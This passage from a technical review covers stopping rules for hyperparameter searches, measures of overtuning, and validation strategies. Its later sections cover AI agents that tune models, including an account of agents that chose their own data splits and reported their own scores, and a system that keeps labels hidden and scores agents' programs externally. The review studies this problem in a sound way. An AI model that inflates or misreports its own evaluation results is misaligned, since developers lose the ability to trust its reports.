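| The same rule with a threshold about 1.5 times as high | 58% | 22% | 1.3% | 0.6% |

The new rule preserved accuracy much better than the others, but largely because it let searches run longer. The fairest comparison is on random forests, where the version with the higher threshold saved slightly more time and lost slightly less accuracy than stopping after 50 trials without a new best. Adapting the stopping point to the data therefore seems to help only a little.

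Every rule in the table raised the average test error compared with running all 200 trials. Makarova and colleagues found cases where stopping early lowered the error, which they take as a sign of overfitting. In these experiments, the rule reduced computation but slightly lowered average accuracy. This trade-off may depend on the learning algorithm. Schneider and colleagues report that in an earlier version of the study, the test performance of elastic nets, a kind of linear model, often declined during long searches.

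Without cross-validation, there are no fold scores to calculate a threshold from, so the user must choose the acceptable regret. Makarova and colleagues tried this in 200 searches on four datasets where they knew the best available score. With an acceptable regret of 0.01, the rule ended all 200 searches early, and 41 of them missed the target. With 0.0001, it ended 112 early, and 12 of those missed the target.

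### Stopping near the best validation score

*Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds* (Wilson, 2024) lets the user set a stopping target, such as a 95% probability of being within half a point of the best available score. The program draws many random functions from the surrogate, each a possible version of how the score varies across the search space, given the results so far. For each function, it finds the best value and checks whether the candidate configuration comes within half a point of it. Wilson reserves half of the permitted 5% failure probability for errors in this simulation, so the candidate has to pass in at least 97.5% of draws. The program starts with 64 draws and adds more until it can tell with confidence whether the true share is above or below 97.5%. It returns the configuration with the highest share, so the method also specifies which configuration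 to commit to.

Comparing the candidate with the best value in the same draw avoids a weakness in Makarova and colleagues' estimate. In the example above, the incumbent's optimistic and pessimistic estimates are 0.8 points apart, so the estimated regret can't fall below 0.8 points while that uncertainty remains, even if no other configuration could be better. In Wilson's noisier simulations with a correct surrogate, a version of the earlier rule with a fixed threshold typically ran to the limits of 128, 256 and 512 trials, while Wilson's rule stopped after medians of 23, 86 and 235 trials, respectively.

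Wilson proves that the search eventually stops and returns a configuration that meets the target with the required probability. The proof assumes that the function being optimised behaves like a draw from the surrogate, and that the search would eventually explore every part of the space. With a correct surrogate, 96% to 100% of runs met the target, where 95% was required. When the program had to estimate the surrogate's settings from the results, it was sometimes overconfident. On a standard test function with six variables, a third of runs overestimated how smooth the function was and settled on the wrong minimum.

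Nearly all of Wilson's runs on two real tuning tasks succeeded, but the tasks were easy enough that fixed budgets of 11 and 8 trials would have given 95% success. Wilson warns that such easy tasks may have masked failures, and recommends cautious assumptions about smoothness and a large fixed budget as a backup.

In May 2026, Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, replaced the simulation with a formula. It applies to GP-UCB, a search method that always tries the configuration with the best optimistic estimate. If the surrogate is nearly certain about even that configuration, no other can be much better. Earlier theory turned this idea into a limit on the regret of the configuration chosen at trial *t*,

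2√β σ + 1/*t*²,

where σ is the surrogate's standard deviation for that configuration. Wang and colleagues reduce this limit by about 30% and stop when it falls below the user's tolerance. Their guarantee covers every trial at once, so a developer can check the limit as often as they like, and each check takes less than a thousandth of a second. But it assumes that the function is a draw from a surrogate whose settings the developer already knows.

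Even when that was true, the rule was very cautious. Every search succeeded, but those with six variables averaged 483 or 510 trials out of 512, depending on the noise. When the program had to estimate the settings, searches stopped much sooner, and only 72% and 60% succeeded.

Wang and colleagues also tuned a random forest to recognise handwritten digits and a support vector machine to recognise clothing. Their rule succeeded in 78% of the digit searches and 76% of the clothing searches, against a target of 95%. Wilson's rule succeeded in 62% and 60%. Searches that used the full budget also missed the target, at 94% and 88%, so the stopping rules explain only part of the shortfall.

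These success rates also exaggerate the practical differences. On the clothing task, success meant a validation error of at most 16.5% on 2,000 images. The final error averaged 15.5% with the full budget, 15.8% with Wang and colleagues' rule and 16.1% with Wilson's. A single score at that level has a standard error of about 0.8 points, which is larger than the gap between the full budget and either rule. A developer with a guarantee of being close to the best validation score still doesn't know whether the last fraction of a point will carry over to new data.

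### Stopping when another trial costs too much

*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes ending the search when no untried configuration has an expected improvement greater than the cost of trying it. The rule requires an exchange rate between performance and cost. For example, a developer who would spend 1,000 seconds to gain one percentage point of accuracy should run a 600-second trial only if its expected improvement is more than 0.6 points. If every trial has the same cost, this is Nguyen and colleagues' rule with a threshold the developer can interpret.

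Xie and colleagues prove that, with either of two matching search methods, the expected sum of final regret and total cost is no higher than if the search had ended after its first trial. No stronger guarantee is possible in general, because stopping at once is the best choice when trials are costly enough. The proof assumes a correct surrogate and noise-free scores.

Xie and colleagues tested their rule on recorded results from 35 datasets, choosing configurations by validation error and judging them by test error. The rule ranked in the top three of seven stopping rules on 21 to 28 datasets, depending on the search method and exchange rate. With one search method, it missed the top three at every exchange rate on eight datasets, six of which had fewer than 10,000 examples. This led them to examine whether validation and test scores ranked the configurations differently on such datasets.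 A rule that weighs gains in validation score against cost does not account for such a mismatch.

In further tests on six datasets, a version of Makarova and colleagues' rule reached the limit of 200 trials in 585 of 600 searches, while the cost-aware rule reached it in 16. But Xie and colleagues gave this version of Makarova's rule a fixed threshold of 0.01 and measured errors on a scale of 0 to 100, so the threshold was apparently a hundredth of a percentage point. The original rule's threshold would often be far higher, so these tests are little evidence of how that rule would perform.

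Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Freeze-thaw Bayesian Optimization for Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning*, apply similar reasoning to partly trained models. In a freeze-thaw search, the program can pause one model's training, work on another and return to the first later. After each pass through the training data, it decides which model to train next and whether to end the whole search. The user's preferences take the form of a utility, such as

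accuracy − α × (passes used / passes allowed).

Users who cannot choose a value for α can compare pairs of outcomes instead. About 30 comparisons are enough to estimate α if the formula has the right functional form.

The search ends when utility has fallen too far below its peak. The permitted drop is a share of the estimated range between the best and worst possible utility, and the share is larger when more training is more likely to raise utility again. If the chance of that is 50%, the share is 20%. Suppose α is 0.25, the user allows 300 passes, and utility ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. Each pass then lowers utility by the equivalent of 0.083 percentage points of accuracy, so with a 50% chance of improvement the search can continue for 120 passes without progress.

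On one benchmark with α set to 0.25, searches with a fixed limit of 20% fell short of the best possible utility by 8.5% of the range. Letting the limit vary reduced the shortfall to 1.7%. Lee and colleagues support the rule with experiments rather than a proof. They calculated utility from validation performance, so a lucky score counts as a real gain.

### One search, three answers

The three reasons for stopping can lead to different decisions about the same search. Suppose the plausible remaining gain is 0.7 points and the incumbent's score has a standard error of 0.9 points. The most promising trial has an expected improvement of 0.1 points and would use resources equivalent to 0.05 points. Each of the last two columns of the table changes only one of these conditions.

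| Reason for stopping | Stop when | Original search | Four times as much validation data | Trials cost three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the best validation score | The plausible gain is below 0.5 points | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| Trials cost too much | The expected improvement is below the cost | Continue | Continue | Stop |
| Noise outweighs the gain | The plausible gain is below one standard error | Stop | Continue | Stop |

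Only the noise-based rule directly ends the search sooner when the validation set is small or noisy, as a developer worried about overfitting that set would want. It ends the search because the remaining gains are hard to measure, not because further trials would make the model worse. When all the candidates come from one source and have equally noisy scores, as in an earlier example, a longer search can keep finding better models even while the validation gap grows.

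### Early stopping and overtuning

Schneider and colleagues tested whether Makarova and colleagues' rule reduces overtuning, which they measured as the share of a search's best improvement in true performance that it later lost. The searches used HEBO, a Bayesian optimisation program, on ten two-class problems with 500 to 5,000 examples, and ran for up to 250 trials of five-fold cross-validation scored by AUC. They compared full searches with ones that the rule had cut short.

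Among searches with some overtuning, early stopping reduced the share of improvement lost by about 24%, so a search that would have lost 10% of its improvement would lose about 7.6%. The effect was statistically significant, but Schneider and colleagues consider it small. A 2023 rule by Ishibashi and colleagues stops the search when another trial would hardly change the expected best score. According to Schneider and colleagues, this rule saved time but did not always prevent overtuning.

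They suggest several reasons for the small effect. Overtuning is already milder with five-fold cross-validation than with a single validation set, and usually milder with HEBO than with random search, so the rule had little left to correct. The rule may also have ended some searches before they found configurations that were really better. Its threshold depends on an estimate of the cross-validation score's variance, and Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no estimate of this variance from a single run can be unbiased for all data.

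A shorter search has fewer chances to overtune, so less overtuning does not necessarily mean a better model. In an example from Schneider and colleagues, one search tries a single configuration, with a true error of 35%, and so cannot overtune. Another tries ten configurations and replaces an incumbent whose true error is 20% with a final choice whose true error is 22%. The longer search overtunes by two points, but its final model's true error is still 13 points lower than that of the shorter search.

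## 2018 to 2026: how often longer tuning selects a worse model

Stopping a search early can protect a model only if long searches often end with a worse configuration than one they had already found. In 2024, Nagler, Schneider and colleagues listed a formal definition of this problem as future work in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*. A year later, Schneider and colleagues defined the problem formally and used the definition to count cases in thousands of recorded searches.

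### Three measures of the same search

Let *v*ₜ be the validation error of the incumbent after trial *t*, and *e*ₜ its true error. Then

validation gap = *e*ₜ − *v*ₜ

overtuning = *e*ₜ − min(*e*₁, …, *e*ₜ)

relative overtuning = overtuning / (*e*₁ − min(*e*₁, …, *e*ₜ)).

The denominator of relative overtuning is the largest improvement in true error that any incumbent made over the first configuration. A value of 0.1 means that the search later lost a tenth of that improvement. A value of 1 means that it lost all the improvement, and above 1 the final model is worse than the first one tried.

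Here are the three measures for an invented search of five trials, with errors in percent.

| Trial | Validation error | True error | Incumbent | Validation gap | Overtuning | Relative overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0 | 25.0 | Trial 1 | 1.0 | 0 | Undefined |
| 2 | 26.0 | 24.0 | Trial 1 | 1.0 | 0 | Undefined |
| 3 | 20.5 | 21.0 | Trial 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 21.0 | 20.0 | Trial 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
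| 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 | Trial 5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

The search ends with a model whose true error is 22%, although an earlier incumbent had a true error of 21%. Trial 4 had a lower true error than either, but it does not count towards overtuning because it never had the best validation score. Schneider and colleagues use *test regret* for the gap in true error between the final model and the best configuration tried, whether or not that configuration was ever the incumbent. Test regret is 2.0 points here.

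When one incumbent replaces another, the definitions imply that

change in true error = growth in the gap − fall in validation error.

Between trials 3 and 5, the validation error fell by 2.0 points, but the gap between validation and true error grew by 3.0, so the true error rose by 1.0. A growing gap therefore does harm only when it grows by more than the validation error falls. In an example from Schneider and colleagues, one configuration has a validation error of 30% and a true error of 40%, and the next has 20% and 35%. The gap widens from 10 points to 15, but the second model is still the better choice because its true error is lower.

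### Seven collections of recorded searches

To measure overtuning in practice, Schneider and colleagues replayed searches from seven public collections. Each collection records a validation score and a separate test score for every configuration, so the test score can stand in for true performance. Every search was either random or a full grid that they could treat as random.

About 60% of the searches analysed showed no overtuning, and about 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10%, further tuning erased all the earlier improvement or left the model worse than at the start.

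These shares exclude roughly 38.5% of searches. In those, no incumbent improved on the first configuration's test performance by more than 0.001 on a scale of 0 to 1, so the denominator of relative overtuning was zero or too small to use. The 10% is therefore about 6% of all searches. Tuning could have done harm in more than 6%, because the excluded group includes any search whose later incumbents were all worse than the first configuration.

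Noise in the test scores has the opposite effect. If two incumbents are equally good, the later one will score worse on a finite test set about half the time, and the calculation will count the difference as a small amount of overtuning even though none occurred.

The collections also differ greatly from one another, so the overall percentages depend on which of them contribute the most searches.

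| Collection | Models and data | Configurations per search | Overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet | Neural networks on 4 regression datasets | 62,208 | Almost none |
| LCBench | Neural networks on 35 classification datasets | 2,000 | Minimal |
| PD1 | Large neural networks on 18 tasks | At least 1,300 | Minimal |
| Nagler and colleagues | 4 learning algorithms on 10 two-class datasets, cut to 500 to 5,000 rows | 500 | In over half of searches, and severe in over 15% |
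| WDTB | 8 learning algorithms on 45 datasets | About 400 | Greatest for classification scored by accuracy |
| TabRepo | 9 learning algorithms on 175 datasets | 30 to about 200 | In over half of searches, and severe in over 15% |
| TabZilla | Tree ensembles, neural networks and simpler models on 176 datasets | About 29 | Greatest for neural networks |

The three collections with the longest searches had the least overtuning, so a high number of trials is not enough to cause it.

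Two papers from November 2026 looked for the same problem. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* compares several tuning methods and finds that validation and test results improved together, and that no method overfit enough to need early stopping. On its hyperparameter tasks, both curves levelled off at the same time, which suggests that the search space held no better configurations. *TabBioMed*, a benchmark of biomedical tables, compares limits of 25, 50, 100 and 200 configurations and flags every dataset on which a higher limit improves the validation score but worsens the test score. It also warns that a flat curve can mean only that the search hit its time limit or kept the same configuration.

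### What makes overtuning more likely

The collection from Nagler and colleagues allows a closer look because it covers every combination of the conditions they studied. They tuned four learning algorithms for three performance measures, on three dataset sizes, with four ways of scoring a configuration. With ten datasets and ten repeats, they ran 14,400 random searches of 500 trials each.

Schneider and colleagues fitted two statistical models to these searches. One predicts the odds that a search shows any overtuning, and the other predicts the size of the relative overtuning when it occurs. The table converts the models' coefficients into multipliers, so 0.75 means a reduction of a quarter. A single split uses 80% of the data for training and the other 20% for validation. CatBoost, like XGBoost, builds a sequence of decision trees. Log loss scores the predicted probabilities instead of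 the predicted classes.

| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Size of relative overtuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 rows instead of 500 | × 0.76 | × 0.88 |
| 5,000 rows instead of 500 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of a single split | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| Five-fold cross-validation repeated five times instead of a single split | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| AUC instead of accuracy | × 2.1 | × 0.80 |
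| Log loss instead of accuracy | × 1.2 | × 0.46 |
| Neural network instead of elastic net | × 3.3 | × 3.4 |
| XGBoost instead of elastic net | × 3.8 | × 8.8 |
| CatBoost instead of elastic net | × 5.0 | × 15 |

More data and more careful scoring help on both counts but don't eliminate the problem. For CatBoost tuned for accuracy on a typical dataset, the first model predicts a 72% chance of some overtuning after 500 trials with 500 rows and a single split. Repeated cross-validation lowers this to 62% with 500 rows and 46% with 5,000.

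Overtuning was more frequent but smaller with AUC and log loss than with accuracy. It may be less frequent with accuracy because accuracy on 100 validation examples can take only 101 values, so configurations often tie and the incumbent changes less often.

CatBoost's multiplier of 15 probably exaggerates the damage. Relative overtuning divides the loss by the available improvement, so it becomes large whenever tuning can improve the model only slightly, a weakness that Schneider and colleagues point out. In absolute terms, CatBoost's final test regret was only 0.7 points higher than elastic net's, while the neural network's was 1.2 points higher.

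Longer searches overtuned more often, but the effect flattened. Compared with the start of a search, the fitted odds of overtuning were 1.5 times as high after 100 trials, 2.1 times after 250, and 2.4 times at their peak near trial 380. The odds then dipped to 2.2 times at trial 500, though the dip may only reflect the curve Schneider and colleagues chose to fit. The size of relative overtuning rose by only about 20% over the whole search.

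The effect would flatten because overtuning can increase only when the incumbent changes, which happens less often as the search continues. In a random search, the *n*th trial has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new best, so we would expect about 6.1 incumbents in the first 250 trials and only 0.7 more in the next 250. Ending such a search at 250 trials instead of 500 would therefore prevent little overtuning.

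These results are exploratory. Schneider and colleagues left out interactions between the conditions, and they warn that with so much data even negligible effects are statistically significant.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Earlier work had reached conflicting conclusions about whether more trials cause more overfitting. *Analysing the Overfit of the auto-sklearn Automated Machine Learning Tool* (Fabris and Freitas, 2019) found no significant link between the number of trials and the validation gap. *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, 2025) found such a link for Bayesian optimisation. It also found a larger gap for Bayesian optimisation than for random search. Schneider and colleagues found less severe overtuning with Bayesian optimisation than with random search, but the three studies measured different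 things.

| | Fabris and Freitas | Schröder and colleagues | Schneider and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning method | auto-sklearn, which combines models found by Bayesian optimisation | SMAC3 (Bayesian optimisation) and random search | HEBO and SMAC3 (both Bayesian optimisation) and random search |
| Searches | One 30-hour search on each of 17 datasets | 100 searches per method on each of 64 datasets, with 250 trials each | Ten repeats on ten datasets in each setting, with 250 trials each |
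| Comparison | Final validation gap against number of iterations, across datasets | Average gap of the configurations proposed at each trial, within a dataset | Final incumbent against earlier incumbents in the same search |
| Result | No significant link | Gap grows under Bayesian optimisation on 41 of 48 classification datasets and 3 of 16 regression datasets | Bayesian optimisation overtunes slightly more often but less severely |

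Fabris and Freitas compared datasets that had little in common. On one with 43,500 training examples, auto-sklearn completed only 8 iterations in 30 hours and did not overestimate its AUC. On one with 1,097, it completed 332 and overestimated its AUC by 0.174. Differences in dataset size and difficulty could hide or mimic an effect of the number of iterations. The correlation between iterations and overestimation was 0.31, but with 17 datasets it had to exceed about 0.66 to meet their strict significance threshold.

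Their plots of individual searches, however, show that on three datasets, all with fewer than 1,100 training examples, the validation AUC rose while the test AUC fell. On 11 of the 17 datasets, the final test AUC was within 0.01 of its value after one iteration.

Schröder and colleagues separated two sources of the validation gap. One is picking the best of many scores, which random search does too. The other is adaptive reuse, which only Bayesian optimisation adds. To isolate adaptive reuse, they repeated the search 100 times and averaged the gap over the configurations proposed at a given trial, whether or not the search kept them. In random search this average should stay near zero, because no trial depends on earlier ones.

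On one dataset examined in detail, with a validation set of 500 examples, the average gap under Bayesian optimisation grew steadily to about 0.8 percentage points by the last trials. The configuration the search finally chose had a gap of 2.2 points. With ten-fold cross-validation, the figures were 0.5 and 1.3 points. Most of the final gap therefore came from picking the best score, but adaptive reuse also had a measurable effect.

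It is less clear whether having more classes protects against overfitting, as theory suggests it should. Schröder's 2024 master's thesis, *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, found that it did not. The later paper of the same title found less adaptive overfitting on datasets with more than two classes, but the difference was only just significant.

Larger validation sets shrank the gap for random search faster than for Bayesian optimisation. The gap for Bayesian optimisation was 1.1 times that for random search with 100 validation examples, and 3.3 times with 5,000. Bayesian optimisation still found models that did better on test data.

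A search can have a larger gap between validation and true error and still overtune less. Suppose two searches both start from a true error of 25%. Random search reaches 21% at best and ends at 22%, with a validation error of 20%. Bayesian optimisation reaches 19% at best and ends at 19.5%, with a validation error of 16.5%. Bayesian optimisation has the larger gap (3 points against 2), but it loses only 8% of its improvement, while random search loses 25%.

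Schneider and colleagues observed both effects in the same data. Compared with random search, SMAC3 increased the validation gap by 0.4 points of AUC and the odds of overtuning by 21%, but reduced the size of relative overtuning by 23%. HEBO reduced it by 26% and had lower test regret. The researchers suggest that Bayesian optimisation is better at finding configurations that really are strong, and that its surrogate model may smooth out some of the noise.

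### Scoring configurations more reliably

A developer can reduce overtuning by making each score less noisy. In the 14,400 random searches, five-fold cross-validation reduced test regret by 0.6 points compared with a single split, using five times as many training runs. Repeating the cross-validation five times used 25 times as many runs as a single split but increased the reduction only to 0.7 points.

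In *A comparison of hyperparameter tuning procedures for clinical prediction models* (2024), Dunias, Van Calster and colleagues found no clear benefit from repeating cross-validation. They tuned random forests and three kinds of regression on simulated patient data with 8 or 16 input variables. These models have few hyperparameters, so tuning is less likely to select a configuration that scored well by chance.

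Another option is to draw a new random split for every configuration, which takes no extra computation. Lévesque tested this in a 2018 thesis by tuning support vector machines on 118 datasets, and found that it gave slightly lower error on new data than using the same split throughout. This is surprising because a shared split seems fairer, since any luck common to all configurations cancels out.

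Nagler and colleagues worked out when it helps to use a new split for each configuration. If each validation set is a random 20% of the data, two sets share on average 20% of their examples, so the correlation between two configurations' scores falls to a fifth of its value under a shared split. Cross-validation scores each configuration on every example regardless of how the data is divided into folds, so new splits should have almost no effect.

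Lower correlation is useful if a shared split happens to favour some regions of the search space over others. Suppose five similar configurations are 80% accurate, five others are 79% accurate, and each score has a standard error of two points. If the chance error on a shared split is the same within each group but independent between the groups, the better group gets the higher score 64% of the time. With a new split for each configuration, the errors are all independent, so at least one of the five better configurations will probably score well, and the top score comes from the better group about 70% of the time. But if all ten configurations had the same error on a shared split, the better group would always score higher, and new splits would make the choice worse. Nagler and colleagues also found, in theory and simulations, that new splits help when the best configurations differ little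 in quality and their errors are only weakly correlated.

In the experiments tuned for AUC, drawing a single new split for each configuration produced final models about as good as those from ordinary five-fold cross-validation, with a fifth of the training runs. Both random search and Bayesian optimisation benefited. When tuning for log loss on small samples, however, redrawing the split usually made the final model worse.

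Schneider and colleagues also found that the effect of new splits depended on the setting. Across all settings, new splits slightly increased overtuning and had no significant effect on test regret. For a single split scored by AUC, new splits reduced the odds of overtuning by 23% and its size by 24%, and lowered test regret by 0.6 points. They also raised the validation gap by 5.5 points, because the best score is more extreme when the random errors in the scores are more independent. A developer who judged new splits by this gap would have rejected them even though they improved the choice of model.

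### Committing to something other than the best score

Changing the rule for choosing the final model can help even after the search has finished. Early stopping leaves that rule unchanged, and in the comparison by Schneider and colleagues, it produced a worse final model almost as often as a better one.

With Bayesian optimisation, a developer can choose the configuration that the surrogate predicts is best instead of the one with the best raw score. If one configuration scores 85% while its close neighbours score about 80%, the surrogate will usually predict something in between, so the configuration with the best prediction may be one whose neighbours also scored well. Lévesque found that this improved performance on new data beyond the gain from new splits. The method depends on the surrogate estimating the noise well, and Nagler and colleagues did not include it in their large experiments.

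A developer can also set aside a *selection set*, which the search never uses, and choose among the leading configurations by their scores on it. The luck that put those configurations in the lead doesn't affect these scores. But Lévesque found that a selection set made the final models worse, because it left less data for the search. The scores are also noisy when data are scarce. On 100 examples, the score of an 80% accurate model has a standard error of four points, often more than the differences between the leading configurations. ML-Plan, an AutoML program, avoids giving up data permanently by searching on part of the training data and then scoring the best configurations again on all of it.

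Schröder combined Bayesian optimisation with Thresholdout, the 2015 method that hides most holdout scores, to limit the information available to the search. On the classification datasets, this made the validation scores more accurate by reducing the validation gap by 12%, but the chosen configurations performed 0.3% worse on test data.

Under more cautious rules, the developer deliberately passes over the top-scoring configuration. Ng's LOOCVCV selects one from a lower percentile of the ranking. Under the better-known *one-standard-error rule*, the developer takes the simplest model whose cross-validation error is within one standard error of the lowest. If the lowest error is 20% with a standard error of 1.5 points, that is the simplest model with an error of at most 21.5%.

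Dunias and colleagues warn against this rule for models that estimate patients' risks from a few variables. In one simulation, they generated 500 datasets, each with 408 patients and eight input variables, and 30% of patients had the outcome. They tested each model on 100,000 new patients and measured the *calibration slope*, which is 1 when the predicted risks are spread out by the right amount and above 1 when they lie too close to the average. The table shows median slopes and average errors in predicted risk for ten-fold cross-validation.

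| Model | Slope, lowest error | Slope, one-standard-error rule | Risk error, lowest error | Risk error, one-standard-error rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1.10 | 2.05 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Lasso regression | 1.04 | 1.72 | 4.7 points | 7.8 points |
| Elastic net | 1.10 | 2.01 | 4.7 points | 8.1 points |
| Random forest | 1.15 | 1.29 | 7.2 points | 7.7 points |

With a slope of 2.05, a patient whose true risk is 60% would receive a prediction of about 44%, and one whose true risk is 10% would receive about 18%. The model still ranked patients by risk almost as well, with the AUC falling by at most 0.007. A developer who checked only the AUC would therefore miss errors that could badly mislead a doctor who used the predicted risk to decide on treatment.

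The rule probably goes too far because the standard error of one score overstates the uncertainty in comparing two similar models, which is also why Makarova and colleagues' stopping threshold can be too high. The damage was smaller with larger samples and with repeated cross-validation, where the ridge slope was 1.49. Dunias and colleagues suggest that the rule may work better for data with very many input variables.

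They also applied the tuning methods to real data on ovarian tumours, developing each model on 338 women and testing it on more than 5,500 others. The one-standard-error rule again gave ridge regression a slope above 2. For random forests, the usual rule gave a slope of 0.70, so the predictions were too extreme. The one-standard-error rule gave a slope of 1.35 and a slightly higher AUC.

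## 2025 and 2026: AI agents that tune models on their own

Schneider and colleagues replayed searches in which every configuration came from a list or range set by a person. By 2025, developers were also giving the whole tuning process to AI agents, which are language models that write code, run it and act on the results. An agent can rewrite any part of a training program, so it can try configurations outside any list or range that a person has set.

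### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, released autoresearch, a 630-line program that lets an AI agent improve how a small language model trains. VentureBeat describes the loop the agent runs.

1. The agent reads the training code and thinks of a change, such as a new learning rate or a deeper network.
2. It edits the code and trains the model for five minutes.
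3. It measures the validation loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text. Lower is better.
4. If the loss is the lowest so far, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise, it restores the previous code.
5. It returns to step 1.

According to programmerraja's *Autoresearch*, a guide to the code, every score comes from the same file of validation text, which the agent never uses for training. In one overnight run, the agent completed 126 experiments and lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697. In a two-day run, it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 improvements.

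Karpathy's written instructions forbid the agent to stop on its own. Verdent quotes them as including the words "NEVER STOP" and telling the agent not to ask whether it has reached a good stopping point, but to continue "until you are manually stopped". The five-minute limit applies only to each training run, not to the whole search. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that an analyst described the same file as telling the agent when to stop looping, but the quoted text contradicts this.

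The instructions do limit which changes the agent should keep. According to Verdent, a tiny improvement is not worth keeping if it makes the code much more complicated, but a change that deletes code without losing performance is always worth keeping. The agent has to judge what counts as tiny.

Some of the changes the agent keeps will have scored better only by chance. If none of the 700 changes had any real effect, the agent would still set about six new best scores. It found about 20, which suggests that many were real improvements but doesn't show which ones.

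A search that never stops can also waste time when a fault goes unnoticed. On O'Reilly's website, a user describes an overnight run of 40 experiments in which the agent kept nine changes but none from experiments 30 to 38. The user read the logs and found that a linter, a program that checks and corrects code, had been changing a learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 whenever the agent saved its file. The agent did not detect this and kept proposing experiments, wasting about four hours of computing.

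A rule that paused the search after a stall might have revealed the fault sooner, but runs of nine experiments without a new best are common at that stage even when nothing is wrong. An agent can also respond to a stall by searching more widely. In *FML-bench* (2026), which tests agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks, a simple agent that always builds on its best result nearly matched the best of the other five. A seventh agent, which explores more broadly when improvement stalls, beat all six.

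### Did the experiments spoil the validation set?

In the project's online discussion, a researcher asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set. VentureBeat reports the question but no answer. It quotes Karpathy calling the gains "real and substantial" in reply to another user, who had asked whether the fall from 0.9979 to 0.9697 was noticeable. That reply addresses the size of the gains but not the repeated use of the same validation text.

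Results on larger models provide better evidence. The agent found its 20 improvements on a small model, and VentureBeat reports that they carried over to larger ones. Together they cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Changes that only suited one file of validation text would be unlikely to do this. But the 11% is for all 20 changes combined, so some of them may not help, and a validation file that was still reliable after 700 experiments might not be after 7,000.

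### Agents that score their own work

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, found signs of harm on MLE-bench. In this test, agents enter past Kaggle competitions and win medals according to where they would have placed. The agents wrote complete programs, scored them by five-fold cross-validation and used the scores to decide which program to improve next. On 22 competitions, the best agent won a medal in 47.7% of attempts.

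Toledo and colleagues include a termination rule in their formal description of an agent. The rule could end the search when time runs out, progress stalls or a program scores high enough. In the experiments, the agents stopped after 24 hours or at a maximum number of programs, whichever came first.

When Toledo and colleagues chose each search's final program by its test score instead of its validation score, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method. They take this as evidence of systematic overfitting. But choosing by test score also favors programs that did well on the test set by luck, so a better rule for choosing the final program could have gained at most 9 to 13 points from these searches, and realistically less.

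Some of the same researchers then changed how the agents' programs were scored. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system that runs on eight graphics processors at once and uses a procedure called Hidden Consistent Evaluation.

1. Before the search, the system splits the labelled data at random into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for the final choice. Every program uses the same split.
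2. The agents see the training labels but not the others.
3. A separate process scores each program on the search set and gives the agents only the score.
4. When the search ends, the system commits to the program with the best score on the final 10%, which serves as a selection set.

They tested the system on 30 competitions for 72 hours, with and without this procedure. Without it, the agents chose their own data splits and reported their own scores. The table shows the average share of human competitors that the agents outranked. Each average has a standard error of about four points.

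| Time | With hidden evaluation | Without it | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9% | 43.4% | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 71.8% | 56.8% | 15.0 |
| 72 hours | 76.0% | 56.3% | 19.7 |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute slightly smaller gains to the procedure, 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72. Most of the difference was already present after three hours, so search length can't be the main cause. Between 24 and 72 hours, the agents without hidden evaluation stopped improving but hardly got worse.

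To find out why, Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose the final program by its score on the search set instead of the selection set. This made little difference, and test performance still rose throughout the search. They conclude that the earlier agents' problems came from noisy and faulty scoring rather than from memorising the validation data. For example, a program with a bug in its evaluation code can report a perfect score. No later program can beat that score, so an agent that always builds on the highest-scoring program will keep building on the faulty one.

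Noisy scoring and overfitting partly overlap as explanations, though, because an agent that keeps a program that happened to be scored on an easy data split is still selecting for luck. The experiment also removed the fixed split, the hidden labels and the outside scoring together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes.

Even with hidden evaluation, choosing by test score would have raised the average rank by about four points. That figure includes luck on the test set, so a better rule for choosing which candidate to commit to could have added little. A time limit was still the only stopping rule for the searches, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power.

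### Thirty-four methods tested on six models

A much shorter search, reported in *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), overfit far more clearly. The paper is about agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Testing one model on one benchmark costs about $4,000, so the researchers wanted a small set of tasks that would predict a model's score on a full benchmark.

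Researchers gave a coding agent the results of six models on 107 tasks. The agent wrote methods that pick 32 of the tasks and use a model's results on them to predict its score on all 107. To validate a method, the researchers fitted it to five models, measured its error on the sixth, and repeated this until each model had been left out once. The agent saw only the average error and could then revise its method. The researchers kept the results of a seventh model for testing.

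Over 34 methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00. That rise comes from a single model, so it is not evidence that the methods got worse. But the 2.4-point improvement in validation error did not carry over to that model, and a developer who saw only the validation error would have thought the final method almost perfect.

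The agent had the scores of only six models to guide its search, and there are more than 10²⁷ ways to choose 32 tasks from 107, so a great many sets will predict all six scores almost exactly by chance. Leaving one model out of each fit did not prevent this, because the agent still used the errors on all six to choose its next method.

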